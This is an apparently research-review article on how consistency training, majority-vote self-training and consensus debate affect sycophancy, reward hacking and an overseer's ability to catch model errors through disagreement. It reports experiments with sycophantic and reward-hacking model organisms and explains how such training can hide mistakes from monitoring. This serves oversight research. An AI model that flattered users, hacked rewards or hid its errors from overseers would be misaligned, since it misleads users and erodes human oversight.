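Plain self-training changed sycophancy by an average of −0.7 points. Sycophancy rose by 4.2 to 7.8 points under four of the five methods that select or process answers, and fell by 1.7 points under the fifth, which uses a separate ranking model. Africa and Mani conclude that selecting or revising answers contributes to the rise. But in direct comparisons, only one method was significantly more sycophantic than plain self-training, and most of the methods also sampled more randomly.

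Instruction tuning made a larger difference. Under the five answer-generating methods, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has learned only to predict text. In the instruction-tuned version, which was also trained on human feedback, it fell by 0.2 points. The models that people talk to are normally instruction-tuned, so the warning about sycophancy may matter most for developers who apply consistency training early, before human feedback. The comparison covers only one pair of models and doesn't include ACT or BCT.

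Results also changed with model size. In ten runs on 70-billion-parameter models, covering two models and five methods, reward hacking never fell and rose by 23.0 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell every time. A developer who tested consistency training on a small model could therefore misjudge its effect on a large one.

### Why one fault shrinks and another grows

Africa and Mani hypothesize that the difference arises because consistency training suppresses unstable faults and reinforces stable ones. A model that hacks rewards might hard-code an answer in one reply and repeat a question to inflate a count in the next, while sycophantic replies tend to follow one template of praise and confirmation.

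To support the theory, Africa and Mani compared the training answers that an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model produced for the same prompts. The answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But this measures how much two models differ, while the theory is about how much one model varies when the wording changes. The reversal at 70 billion parameters might also fit the theory if larger models hack rewards more uniformly, but Africa and Mani proposed this hypothesis after seeing the result.

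Suppose a fault appears in a share c of answers to clean prompts and a share w of answers to wrapped ones. Perfect prompt matching moves the second share to c, a change of c − w. If a model errs on 10% of clean prompts and 50% of wrapped ones, the training lowers its error rate on wrapped prompts by 40 percentage points. If it errs on 80% of both, the rate stays the same. Stability across prompts is therefore enough to explain why a fault would survive prompt matching. For the fault to grow, it has to be more common on clean prompts than on wrapped ones, or the training has to do something besides matching.

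Africa and Mani use a similar idea to reconcile their results with those of Irpan and colleagues, who trained ordinary models. Those models' clean answers were usually not sycophantic, so training them to match those answers spread good behaviour. The model organisms were already sycophantic, and Africa and Mani say that these models' clean answers often were too, so the same training spread sycophancy.

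The explanation is plausible in general, but it doesn't fit the paper's greatest-common-divisor example well. The clean prompt in that example contains no opinion to agree with, so if the model correctly answers 7, matching should teach it to say 7 to the user who believes the answer is 14.

A difference in procedure may also have contributed. Irpan and colleagues put the cue before the question, so the clean and wrapped prompts end in the same words and ACT can compare them over those words. In Africa and Mani's examples, the wrapped prompt ends with the user's question "Is this right?" or with a statement about taking risks. The two prompts then share little or no ending, and it isn't clear what matching their final positions would teach the model. Applying one implementation to both ordinary and sycophantic models would distinguish between the two explanations.

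### Testing a model by rephrasing questions

An increase in sycophancy does not necessarily make it harder to detect. If a model still answers 7 when asked directly but confirms 14 more often when a user suggests it, an overseer who tries both wordings will see more contradictions than before. The fault is hidden only if the direct answer is also wrong. Africa and Mani measured how often models agreed with mistaken users, which doesn't show how often the two answers to the same problem differed.

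The danger for the overseer is in ordinary wrong answers that the model doesn't give consistently. Suppose a model answers 1,000 plain questions and gets 200 wrong. When the overseer adds a misleading cue, 100 of those wrong answers change to a different wrong answer, and 160 of the 800 correct ones become wrong. A developer then trains the model until its answers with the cue always match its answers without it.

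| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on plain questions | 200 | 200 |
| Errors on questions with a cue | 360 | 200 |
| Questions on which the two answers differ | 260 | 0 |
| Plain errors that the difference exposes | 100 | 0 |

After the training, users whose prompts contain a misleading cue get 160 fewer wrong answers. But the overseer used to find half of the plain errors by checking the 260 questions where the answers differed, and now finds none. The training has no downside if nobody was using rephrasing to look for errors.

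Neither Irpan and colleagues nor Africa and Mani measured this loss directly. The loss would probably be smaller than in the example, because real training doesn't match answers perfectly. After BCT, Gemma 3 27B still chose the user's wrong answer on about 20% of questions, down from 32%, so many contradictions would remain for an overseer to find. It is unknown whether these contradictions would indicate errors more or less reliably than before.

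Training may weaken the test even if the overseer uses kinds of rewording that the developer left out of training. Gautam and colleagues found that training a model on jailbreaks also made it less sensitive to users' opinions. The overseer would therefore have to measure again, on questions with known answers, how well the left-out rewordings expose errors.

The choice between BCT and ACT could matter too. After BCT, the activations for the two wordings may still differ even when the answers match, and an overseer with access to them could check whether the difference is larger on wrong answers. ACT trains that difference away. From reading a few examples, Irpan and colleagues thought BCT might make a model's replies less varied, which could be a drawback for an overseer who draws repeated samples.

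The simplest safeguard is to keep a copy of the model from before the training. BCT teaches the new model to repeat the old one's answers to plain prompts, so if the old model changes its answer when the overseer rewords a question, the new model's steady answer to that question is worth checking. Running both models takes extra computation, and the comparison becomes less useful as later training moves the new model's answers away from the old one's.

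## Experiments on models trained on their own majority answer

An overseer can also look for disagreement by asking the same question several times in the same words. Training a model on its own majority answer reduces this kind of disagreement.

### Learning from the vote

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on the very questions it has to answer, without seeing the correct answers. Each question goes through four steps:

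1. The model writes 64 answers.
2. A program extracts the final result from each, and the modal result becomes the pseudo-label.
3. For 32 of the answers, the program gives a reward of 1 if the result matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. GRPO compares each reward with the average for that question and makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

Training repeats the same questions many times and takes a new majority vote each time, so if the model has improved, the new labels are better too. Other developers take the majority label from a debate between copies of the model.

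Zuo and colleagues tested the method on two mathematics competitions (AIME and AMC), a set of 500 mathematics problems (MATH-500), and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The table shows percent accuracy before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
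| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The models' accuracy rose above that of their original majority answers, so they had not simply learned to repeat those answers. After training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers on AMC were on average more than 20 points more accurate than its original majority answers. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on one of the tests also improved its scores on the others. On MATH-500, it improved almost as fast as when Zuo and colleagues trained it on the correct answers.

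Some of the gain was probably easy to achieve. Before training, the smaller model solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and wrote more than 2,300 tokens (words or word fragments) per answer, with a limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71% and wrote about 620 tokens per answer. It may already have been able to solve many of these problems and learned to finish its answers. Its accuracy rose by 17 points on the hardest problems, compared with 45 on the easiest.

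### How a wrong majority feeds itself

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, write out the update for a question with a fixed set of possible answers. Each answer has a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. One update changes the score of answer a by

η sₐ(mₐ − f),

where η is the step size, sₐ is the share of samples that gave answer a, f is the share that gave the modal answer, and mₐ is 1 for the modal answer and 0 for all others.

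Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time, the correct one 35% of the time and a second wrong one 25% of the time. With a step size of 1 and samples that match these probabilities exactly, the formula gives:

| Updates | Leading wrong answer | Correct answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| 3 | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| 5 | 79% | 11% | 10% |

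In the first update, the correct answer's score falls by 0.14 and the other wrong answer's by 0.10. Apart from the majority answer, the more popular an answer is, the more its score falls, so the second most popular answer loses the most, even when it is correct.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of a wrong label. The sample's majority answer may differ by chance from the model's most likely answer, or the most likely answer may itself be wrong. Drawing more samples removes only the first cause, so it doesn't help when the most likely answer is wrong. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time, a majority vote of three samples gives the wrong label 65% of the time, a vote of 33 about 88%, and a vote of 101 about 98%.

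Zuo and colleagues argue that a wrong label often does little damage. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the initial labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. When a weak model's wrong answers are scattered, most of them differ from the wrong label and correctly receive no reward, which they call a "Lucky Hit".

The 92% is less reassuring than it sounds because most of those rewards are zeros. On a question with a wrong label, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer and any correct answer gets 0. Fewer rewards are also correct by chance as training concentrates the answers. In the example above, the share of correct rewards falls from 25% to 10% after five updates.

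Average accuracy can hide losses on individual problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked each problem through training, using three models and two tests. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems and mostly became more reliable on them. They got worse on another 21.6%, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. Once a wrong answer had become dominant, the models rarely returned to the correct one. The losses were concentrated in weak models. On MATH-500, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model got worse on 53.8% of problems, compared with 0.8% for Qwen3-4B.

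The Llama figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Lin and colleagues report that by the end of training, the correct answer almost never won the vote on the problems that got worse. If so, even perfect answers to all the other problems would give an accuracy of only about 46%, plus a contribution from any correct minority answers on the problems that got worse. But the reported accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The losses may be real but smaller than the Llama figure suggests.

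In an extreme case, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where nearly all the majority labels were wrong. The share of samples that gave the most common answer rose steadily towards 100%, and accuracy ended at zero. All four training methods they compared, including their own, produced this result for this model on this test.

The model's accuracy barely fell, since it had started at 0.8%. The training would have done more harm to an overseer, because the wrong answers became nearly unanimous and the overseer could not have used disagreement among them as a sign of error.

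Accuracy fell much further in other runs. On mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the same model's accuracy fell from 39.5% to 10.9% after majority-vote training, about the level of guessing. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family improved from 72.4% to 76.1%. Wang and colleagues plot the self-reinforcing vote only for the AIME run, so the smaller model's failure on MMLU-Pro may have had another cause.

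### The chart-reading experiment

*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* reports a training experiment alongside its theorem about when a majority must be right. A program drew each chart in eight styles from the same known data, so the exact answer to every question is known. Khanbayov and Kurban had a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model answer each question for all eight versions, took the majority answer as the label, and fine-tuned the model on those labels. They trained on 250 questions about five types of chart and held out 100 questions about pie charts and charts with logarithmic axes. They ran this five times, with three random seeds on one set of charts and one seed on each of two others.

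| Change after training, range over five runs | Trained chart types | Held-out chart types |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the majority answer | −3.6 to −21.2 points | −10.4 to −27.2 points |
| Accuracy of a single answer | −11.4 to +1.0 points | −8.4 to −18.8 points |
| AUROC of agreement | −0.014 to −0.124 | +0.009 to +0.100 |

On the held-out charts, agreement rose in every run. Its AUROC also rose, so agreement better separated right majority answers from wrong ones, even though more answers were wrong. On the trained chart types, the AUROC fell in every run.

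A higher AUROC doesn't necessarily make accepted answers more reliable. Suppose an overseer reviews answers to 100 chart questions and accepts each one when at least seven of the eight versions match.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct majority answers | 60 | 40 |
| Accepted and correct | 40 | 36 |
| Accepted but wrong | 10 | 18 |
| AUROC of this accept-or-reject rule | 0.71 | 0.80 |
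| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 20% | 33% |

The rule sorts answers better after training, but there are so many more wrong answers that a third of the answers it accepts are wrong. An overseer would be worse off keeping the old threshold, but could benefit from the better sorting by measuring again on questions with known answers and setting a stricter threshold.

Khanbayov and Kurban used one model, one chart generator and one fine-tuning set-up. They describe the direction of the accuracy loss as robust but its size as unstable. On scatter plots, for example, accuracy stayed roughly flat in three runs and fell almost to zero in the other two. Training the model on the correct answers to the same 250 questions would help show how much of the loss came from wrong labels rather than from fine-tuning on such a narrow task.

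Khanbayov and Kurban also acknowledge an opposite result from Kaya and colleagues, who fine-tuned vision-language models on majority labels from altered versions of natural images and reported gains on nine benchmarks. The two experiments used different models and images, and Kaya and colleagues combined the model's predictions word by word instead of voting on whole answers. Khanbayov and Kurban think this kind of training helps only where agreement already correlates closely with correctness. That would explain both results, but nobody has tested it on the two tasks side by side.

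### Why wrong labels can cancel out

Test-time reinforcement learning improves many models, which is puzzling if wrong majorities reinforce themselves. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at whole batches of questions rather than single questions. All the questions share the model's weights, and each update adds up the changes computed from every question in the batch. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Wrong labels therefore matter mainly when many of them push the weights in the same direction.

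Each requested change is a vector. If B vectors have typical length s and average alignment ρ (0 if they share no direction, 1 if they are identical), the length of their sum is

s √(B(1 + (B − 1)ρ)).

The changes from correct labels had an alignment of about 0.02, so if each change is a vector of length 1, a batch of 256 adds up to a length of about 40. If 76 of the labels are wrong and their errors have no common direction, the errors add up to a length of only about 9. The gap widens in larger batches, because the sum of aligned changes grows in proportion to the batch size, while the sum of unaligned changes grows only with its square root.

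Wilson and colleagues measured these quantities in five models. Errors from majority labels were about as unaligned as errors from random rewards. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still made the correct answer more likely on 82% of them.

They then introduced errors of their own by reversing some of the rewards for correct and incorrect responses, some at random and others by a rule based on response length. The table shows how closely the direction of the expected update matched that of an update from fully correct rewards. A value of 1 is a perfect match, though noise can push estimates slightly above 1.

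| Rewards reversed | At random | By response length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Majority voting on the same responses gave the wrong reward 7.5% of the time and scored 0.997. The same error rate can therefore be harmless or ruinous, depending on whether the errors follow a common rule. Wilson and colleagues expect majority labels to fail on widely shared misconceptions, where many questions may push the model in the same direction.

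This is good evidence that a wrong label need not spoil training on its own question, but it doesn't show that training on the majority vote is equivalent to training on correct answers. Wilson and colleagues had to leave out questions on which all 16 sampled answers were wrong, because correct labels produce no update on those questions, while majority voting often does. For a weak model on AIME 2025, nearly every question would be like this. They also trained only one model, from the Qwen family, and they note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

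Training on correct labels also gave better final results. After 20 training steps, the accuracy of the model's majority answer on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels and to 84.5% with correct labels. The accuracy of single answers rose by about 24 points with majority labels and 26 points with correct ones. Majority-vote training had mostly taught the model to give on the first try the answer it would have reached by voting.

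Training on majority labels also increased agreement more than accuracy. At the start, the share of answers that matched the majority was 9 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. This gap grew to 15 points with majority labels but stayed at 9 to 10 with correct labels. An overseer who used the vote share as a confidence score would therefore have become more overconfident, even in a run where wrong labels largely cancelled out.

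The failures described earlier mostly occurred under conditions where cancellation should be weaker. Wilson and colleagues drew training questions from a large collection and found that the shared direction of correct labels begins to dominate at around 40 to 50 questions per batch. Wang and colleagues trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2025 in batches of 24, repeating the set up to 240 times. The chart experiment used labels fixed before training, and Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the untrained model produce much less of the useful update than labels from the current model.

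### When a wrong answer wins for good

Cancellation describes the batch as a whole and leaves open which answer a particular question will settle on. Hwang and colleagues treat this as a race between the two most likely answers. The leader's expected advantage grows with each update, but every update depends on a small sample, and a few lucky votes can put the runner-up ahead early on. In the simplest version of their model, the runner-up wins with probability

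P(Z > g / (σ√η)),

where Z is a standard normal variable, g is the leader's initial advantage in score, η is the step size and σ measures the noise in the votes. If the initial advantage equals σ√η, the runner-up wins 16% of the time. If it is twice that, the runner-up wins 2% of the time. Cutting the step size to a quarter has the same effect as doubling the advantage, so cautious training makes the initial leader safer whether it is right or wrong.

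In a real network, changing one answer's score also changes the others. As the less popular answers lose votes, they may lower the score of one of the two leading answers more than the other's. The simple formula ignores this effect and predicted badly. Hwang and colleagues therefore measured how the scores affect each other in the untrained network and used those measurements to simulate the competition between answers.

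The experiments tested the predictions on three models, using 500 multiple-choice questions per model, each with ten options, and training on one question at a time. The predictions were made before any training, and their mean squared error was 0.06 to 0.08 lower than that of a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards. In a further test on sets of questions, training continued for 300 steps, and no answer that had reached a probability of 95% was later overtaken by another.

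A wrong majority answer therefore wins almost every time if it starts with a clear lead. If the lead is small, the result depends on chance early in training and on the links between answers. For one small Qwen model, the most common answer was wrong and the second most common was right on 113 of the 500 questions. Noise gives the correct answer a chance on these questions, but it can also displace a correct answer that starts in the lead.

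The answer that led at the start won less often when questions were trained together, 68% of the time in sets of 64 questions compared with 83% when each question was trained alone. This agrees with Wilson and colleagues' claim that questions strongly influence one another, but it doesn't show that the influence favours correct answers. The answers were single letters, so a general preference for one letter could be an error that many questions share. Hwang and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for written reasoning or larger models.

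### Remedies and the information they add

A remedy that uses only the votes can't distinguish a confident mistake from a confident correct answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds evidence from outside the model. A tool checks the sampled attempts before the vote, so a popular wrong answer can lose to a less popular one that passes the check. The method works only where a tool can check the work, as in mathematics or programming, and a correct calculation doesn't help if the model misread the question.

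*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards a majority answer only when the consensus is strong. It also uses negative labels, which mark answers as probably wrong, to narrow the search without settling on one answer too early. This avoids training on questions where the model's answers are widely split, but adds no evidence about whether the majority is right when consensus is strong. Late in its training, the AIME 2025 model would have passed a strict consensus test even though almost all its answers were wrong.

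A developer could also add a second model and reward it for exploring answers the first rarely gives. The new candidates might include the correct answer, but novelty isn't evidence that an answer is right, so the developer would still need a way to choose among the candidates. If both models then trained on their joint majority answer, they would also tend to become alike, as partners in co-training do. The closest method with results here is CoVerRL, which trains a verifier together with the model that writes the answers.

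Minority answers contain information that the vote throws away. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the majority reward can never contain more information about correctness than the original answers. If 30 of 64 samples give one answer and 28 give another, the vote treats the 28 like random guesses. Lin and colleagues instead give a small reward to any minority answer with at least a quarter of the votes, as long as the majority answer has recently been changing. Wrong minority answers also get this reward, and a correct answer with fewer votes gets nothing.

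Lin and colleagues also reduce rewards on questions where the majority answer keeps changing, and they often skip updates on questions whose majority was once contested but has since become strong. The table shows average accuracy over four mathematics tests.

| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3% | 36.3% | 19.3% |
| Majority vote | 24.1% | 42.3% | 57.6% |
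| With smaller rewards for unstable majorities | 27.1% | 44.6% | 58.6% |
| With rewards for minority answers | 27.6% | 44.1% | 59.5% |
| With skipped updates | 26.8% | 43.6% | 59.0% |
| With all three | 29.2% | 45.5% | 59.7% |
| CoVerRL | 27.6% | 43.3% | 58.0% |

Each measure helped on its own, although none adds outside information. The improvements over plain majority voting are modest, and some come from very few questions. The largest, from 15.6% to 24.1% for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2025, is a gain of between two and three problems out of 30. With all three measures combined, the share of problems on which the Llama model got worse fell from 60.2% to 28.0%.

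To decide when to skip updates, Lin and colleagues identify risky questions by tracking how often each question's majority answer changes during training. In test-time training, these are the same questions that users want answered, so a developer could save this history and give it to an overseer with the final answers. The overseer could then see which unanimous answers were once closely contested and check those first. The history would not reveal a mistake that dominated from the start.

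## Experiments on debaters rewarded for consensus or for winning

A vote among repeated samples gives an overseer only the answers and how often each one occurred. A debate also produces a transcript, in which the overseer can read objections and see which debaters changed position. The transcript's usefulness depends on whether the debaters are rewarded for agreeing or for winning.

### Two designs that share a name

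Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the competitive version of debate, with a human judge, in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two copies of a model take turns making short statements, and the judge decides who won. The rewards are zero-sum, so each debater gains by exposing a mistake in the other's argument. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would make honest argument the best strategy even on questions the judge could not answer alone. In an early experiment, a classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit recognised 59.4% of digits. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when two opponents competed to convince it.

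*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the cooperative version, in which copies read each other's answers and revise their own. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) reproduce a prompt in this style, which instructs each copy to use the others' solutions as "additional advice". No copy wins, and the system usually returns the majority answer. If a developer then trains the copies to match that majority, their rewards rise together. A copy can earn the reward by persuading the others, but switching to their answer is usually easier.

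The two designs give the overseer different evidence. Debaters who must defend opposite answers always disagree, so their disagreement doesn't indicate that the model's original answer was wrong. The overseer learns instead from their arguments, because an opponent has searched for the strongest objection. In a consensus debate, disagreement in the first round is a real warning, because each copy answered before seeing the others' answers. Agreement in the last round is much harder to interpret, because by then the copies have seen each other's answers and may have been swayed by them.

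Two experiments from 2024 tested debaters that were optimised to win and could read information the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two models argue for different answers. Model judges chose correctly 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% for simple baselines. Making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges find the truth. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to win by having them debate against themselves, which made model judges more accurate. Accuracy did not improve in this way when a model was trained to persuade the judge without an opponent.

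So the opponent seems to matter, not just the pressure to persuade. But both experiments gave the debaters the relevant facts. Two copies of a model with the same misconception might both miss the flaw in an argument, and the judge would never hear the objection.

### Training copies on the majority's reasoning

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) trained debaters for consensus using a method called Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA). Three copies of a small model answer a question, and each then reads the other two answers and responds again. MACA then sorts the responses by whether they support the majority answer from this second round.

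The developer can use this division in several ways. Imitating only the majority responses worked poorly. Methods that contrast the two groups did better, among them DPO, a standard way to train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. For a majority response y⁺ and a minority response y⁻, the loss is

−log σ(β [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]).

Here π(y) is the probability the model now gives to the whole response, π₀(y) is its probability before training, σ is the sigmoid function and β is a constant. The loss falls when majority responses become more likely relative to minority ones. Each response includes its reasoning, and the prompt includes the other copies' first answers, so the model also learns how to respond to those answers.

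The loss has no term for the correct answer. In a sample of 742 problems, 68.0% of the majority responses, which were used as preferred examples, were correct, compared with 28.1% of the minority responses, which were used as rejected examples. In one debate, a car had used 4 gallons over 100 miles, and the question was how far it could go on a 12-gallon tank. One copy correctly answered 300 miles, but the group settled on 48. Training on this debate would teach the model to prefer the reasoning that led to 48. Samanta and colleagues observe that training works mainly by making minority responses less likely, and those are the responses that would alert an overseer.

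Accuracy nevertheless rose in many cases. The table shows the accuracy of the majority answer after a debate on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on MATH, a harder set. The last column shows results from the same DPO training with correct answers in place of majority answers.

| Model | Test | Untrained | Trained on majority | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B | GSM8K | 49.6% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
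| Qwen 2B | MATH | 32.4% | 41.2% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3B | GSM8K | 65.6% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3B | MATH | 37.8% | 51.4% | 50.8% |
| Phi 4B | GSM8K | 79.6% | 84.4% | 83.8% |
| Phi 4B | MATH | 44.4% | 48.6% | 50.2% |
| Llama 8B | GSM8K | 74.0% | 83.0% | 81.6% |
| Llama 8B | MATH | 32.8% | 60.8% | 61.8% |

Training on majority answers did better than training on correct answers in five of the eight comparisons. That is odd, because a correct answer should be at least as good a label. Some of the training on correct answers may have gone badly. With another method, KTO, training on correct answers lowered the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score on GSM8K from 65.6% to 29.4%. The table is good evidence that majority labels can work, but correct labels might achieve more than it shows.

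Samanta and colleagues also limited responses to 256 tokens, which cut many of them off. Without any MACA training, doubling the limit raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on MATH from 32.0% to 60.8% when it answered alone. Training on all three of their datasets had raised it only to 53.2% under the original limit. At 512 tokens, training added 6.4 points instead of 21.2. Much of the original gain on this test therefore seems to come from learning to finish within the limit, although their own breakdown attributes almost none of it to that. When no response was cut off, training still raised accuracy by 6 to 25 points in the three combinations of model and test that they examined.

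### More agreement, and a missing number

Agreement rose too. For the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, all three copies gave the same final answer in 43.4% of debates, up from 13.4%. The share of debates in which no two copies agreed fell from 45.6% to 19.8%.

Neither the text nor the tables give the share of unanimous answers that were wrong, before or after training. An overseer who accepts unanimous answers and reviews the rest would need this number. If 10% of unanimous answers were wrong both before and after training, the mistakes that pass without review would rise from 13 to 43 per 1,000 questions, while the questions to review would fall from 866 to 566. To keep the mistakes at 13, training would have to reduce the share of unanimous answers that are wrong to about 3%.

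After training, the majority answer was wrong on roughly 42% of these questions. The reported accuracy doesn't show how those errors were divided between split and unanimous votes. All of them could be among the split votes, or nearly all among the unanimous ones.

The closest available evidence compares a model's accuracy with the agreement among its repeated answers to the same question. Samanta and colleagues report both for three combinations of model and test, each under three sets of conditions. Agreement rose slightly more than accuracy in all nine cases. In six, the gap widened by less than a point, but for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on MathQA, another mathematics test, it widened by 1.5 to 3.2 points. Vote shares would therefore have overstated accuracy by slightly more than before. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, training on majority votes without debate had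 the same effect, and the gap was larger.

Another result is evidence against the idea that training simply reduced diversity. Samanta and colleagues drew 20 samples per question, and on MATH the share of questions with at least one correct sample rose by 22.4 percentage points. If training had only concentrated the model on answers it already favoured, this share should have stayed level or fallen. Part of the rise may again come from responses that now fit within the limit. The measure also can't show whether wrong answers became more alike as correct answers became more common.

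### Disputes that end in a unanimous mistake

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports the number missing for MACA, but for debates between models that were not trained to agree. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debated 4,158 exam questions, most with ten options, in eight subjects. The models first answered alone, then revised their answers three times after reading summaries of each other's reasoning.

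The models disagreed on 1,963 questions (47%) at the start and 138 (3%) at the end. Of the initially disputed questions, 469 (23.9%) ended in a unanimous wrong answer. On another 117 questions, the models had agreed from the start and ended on a wrong answer. In total, 14.6% of the final unanimous answers were wrong.

The debates may not have caused these errors. Debate followed by a vote was the most accurate of the methods Wang and colleagues compared, and a vote taken at the start might also have been wrong on many of the 469 questions. But an overseer could have seen at the start that the models disagreed, whereas by the end the same questions looked settled.

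Wang and colleagues tried to recover the warning with *conformal prediction*, which replaces a single answer with a set of candidates. Each model gives a probability for every option, and the method averages them. It then uses half of the questions, whose correct answers are known, to set a cut-off that the correct option clears about 95% of the time. On a new question, every option above the cut-off stays in the set. If only one remains, the system acts on it, and if several remain, a person decides. If the new questions resemble the old ones, the set contains the correct answer at least 95% of the time on average. This guarantee applies to all questions together, not to the unanimous ones in particular.

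The table shows how often a set with several candidates flagged a unanimous answer. The last column gives the share of unanimous mistakes where the models had initially disagreed.

| Subject | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Mistakes that began as disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 97.5% | 95.9% | 135 of 162 (83%) |
| Psychology | 91.2% | 43.3% | 42 of 68 (62%) |
| Engineering | 88.0% | 41.1% | 75 of 83 (90%) |
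| Physics | 70.7% | 8.4% | 50 of 58 (86%) |
| Mathematics | 11.4% | 0.6% | 31 of 35 (89%) |
| All eight subjects | 81.9% | 31.9% | 469 of 586 (80%) |

Overall, the method flagged 81.9% of the wrong unanimous answers and 31.9% of the correct ones. Among the unanimous answers it let through, 4.3% were wrong, compared with 14.6% without the method. But it failed in law and mathematics. In law, the cut-off fell to 0.3%, so options stayed in the set even when the models gave them almost no chance, and nearly every question went to a person. In mathematics, the models were right so often that single answers nearly met the 95% target, so the method needed few extra candidates and missed 31 of the 35 mistakes.

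Much simpler rules did about as well. One rule, which flagged every question where the top option's average probability was below 95%, flagged 79.4% of the wrong answers and 26.8% of the correct ones. Wang and colleagues say their method's advantage is its guarantee and its list of candidates, rather than better detection.

An even simpler rule would be to save the first answers and flag every question on which they differed. This needs no stated probabilities or questions with known answers. It would have caught 80% of the unanimous mistakes, almost as many as the conformal method, but it would also have flagged about 40% to 44% of the correct unanimous answers. In mathematics, it would have caught 31 of the 35 mistakes instead of 4, but an overseer would have had to review 256 questions. An overseer with the full record could still find the early disagreements, most of which the debate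 had hidden.

The proportions were similar or worse on two other tests. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, 35.1% of initially disputed questions ended in a unanimous mistake, as did 28.9% of those on a test of graduate-level science.

Consensus training could weaken the first-round rule. After MACA training, a model's separate answers to a question agree more often even when it hasn't seen other debaters' answers, so there would be fewer early disagreements to preserve. For that round, an overseer could again use a copy of the model saved before consensus training.

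### Debate compared with checking alone

If debaters improve because they correct each other, they should do better than models that only check their own work. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested this with teams of ten copies of the same small model, none trained to debate. In the debate condition, each copy read the other nine copies' answers and reasoning and revised its own answer, twice. In the self-correction condition, each copy was also asked to revise but saw only its own previous answer. A vote then decided the team's answer. The questions were arithmetic problems with unusually large numbers and difficult university-level multiple-choice questions.

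| Model and questions | Accuracy, checking alone | Accuracy, debate | Agreement, checking alone | Agreement, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 61.0% | 58.8% | 73.0% | 83.5% |
| Qwen 7B, multiple choice | 66.7% | 60.7% | 81.7% | 90.1% |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 41.0% | 39.3% | 46.5% | 67.6% |
| Llama 8B, multiple choice | 47.7% | 45.0% | 64.0% | 79.6% |
| Ministral 8B, multiple choice | 65.3% | 62.0% | 84.1% | 83.5% |

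Agreement here means the average share of copies that gave the team's most common answer. Debate was less accurate in every row, although the differences for Llama could easily be due to chance. For Qwen and Llama, debate also raised agreement by 8 to 21 points. The gap between agreement and accuracy at least roughly doubled, so an overseer who used the vote share as a measure of confidence would have been much further off after a debate.

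On arithmetic, Ministral scored far lower with debate (20.7%) than alone (48.3%). But Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of its poor performance in debate to responses that ran out of space, so this result is weak evidence about persuasion.

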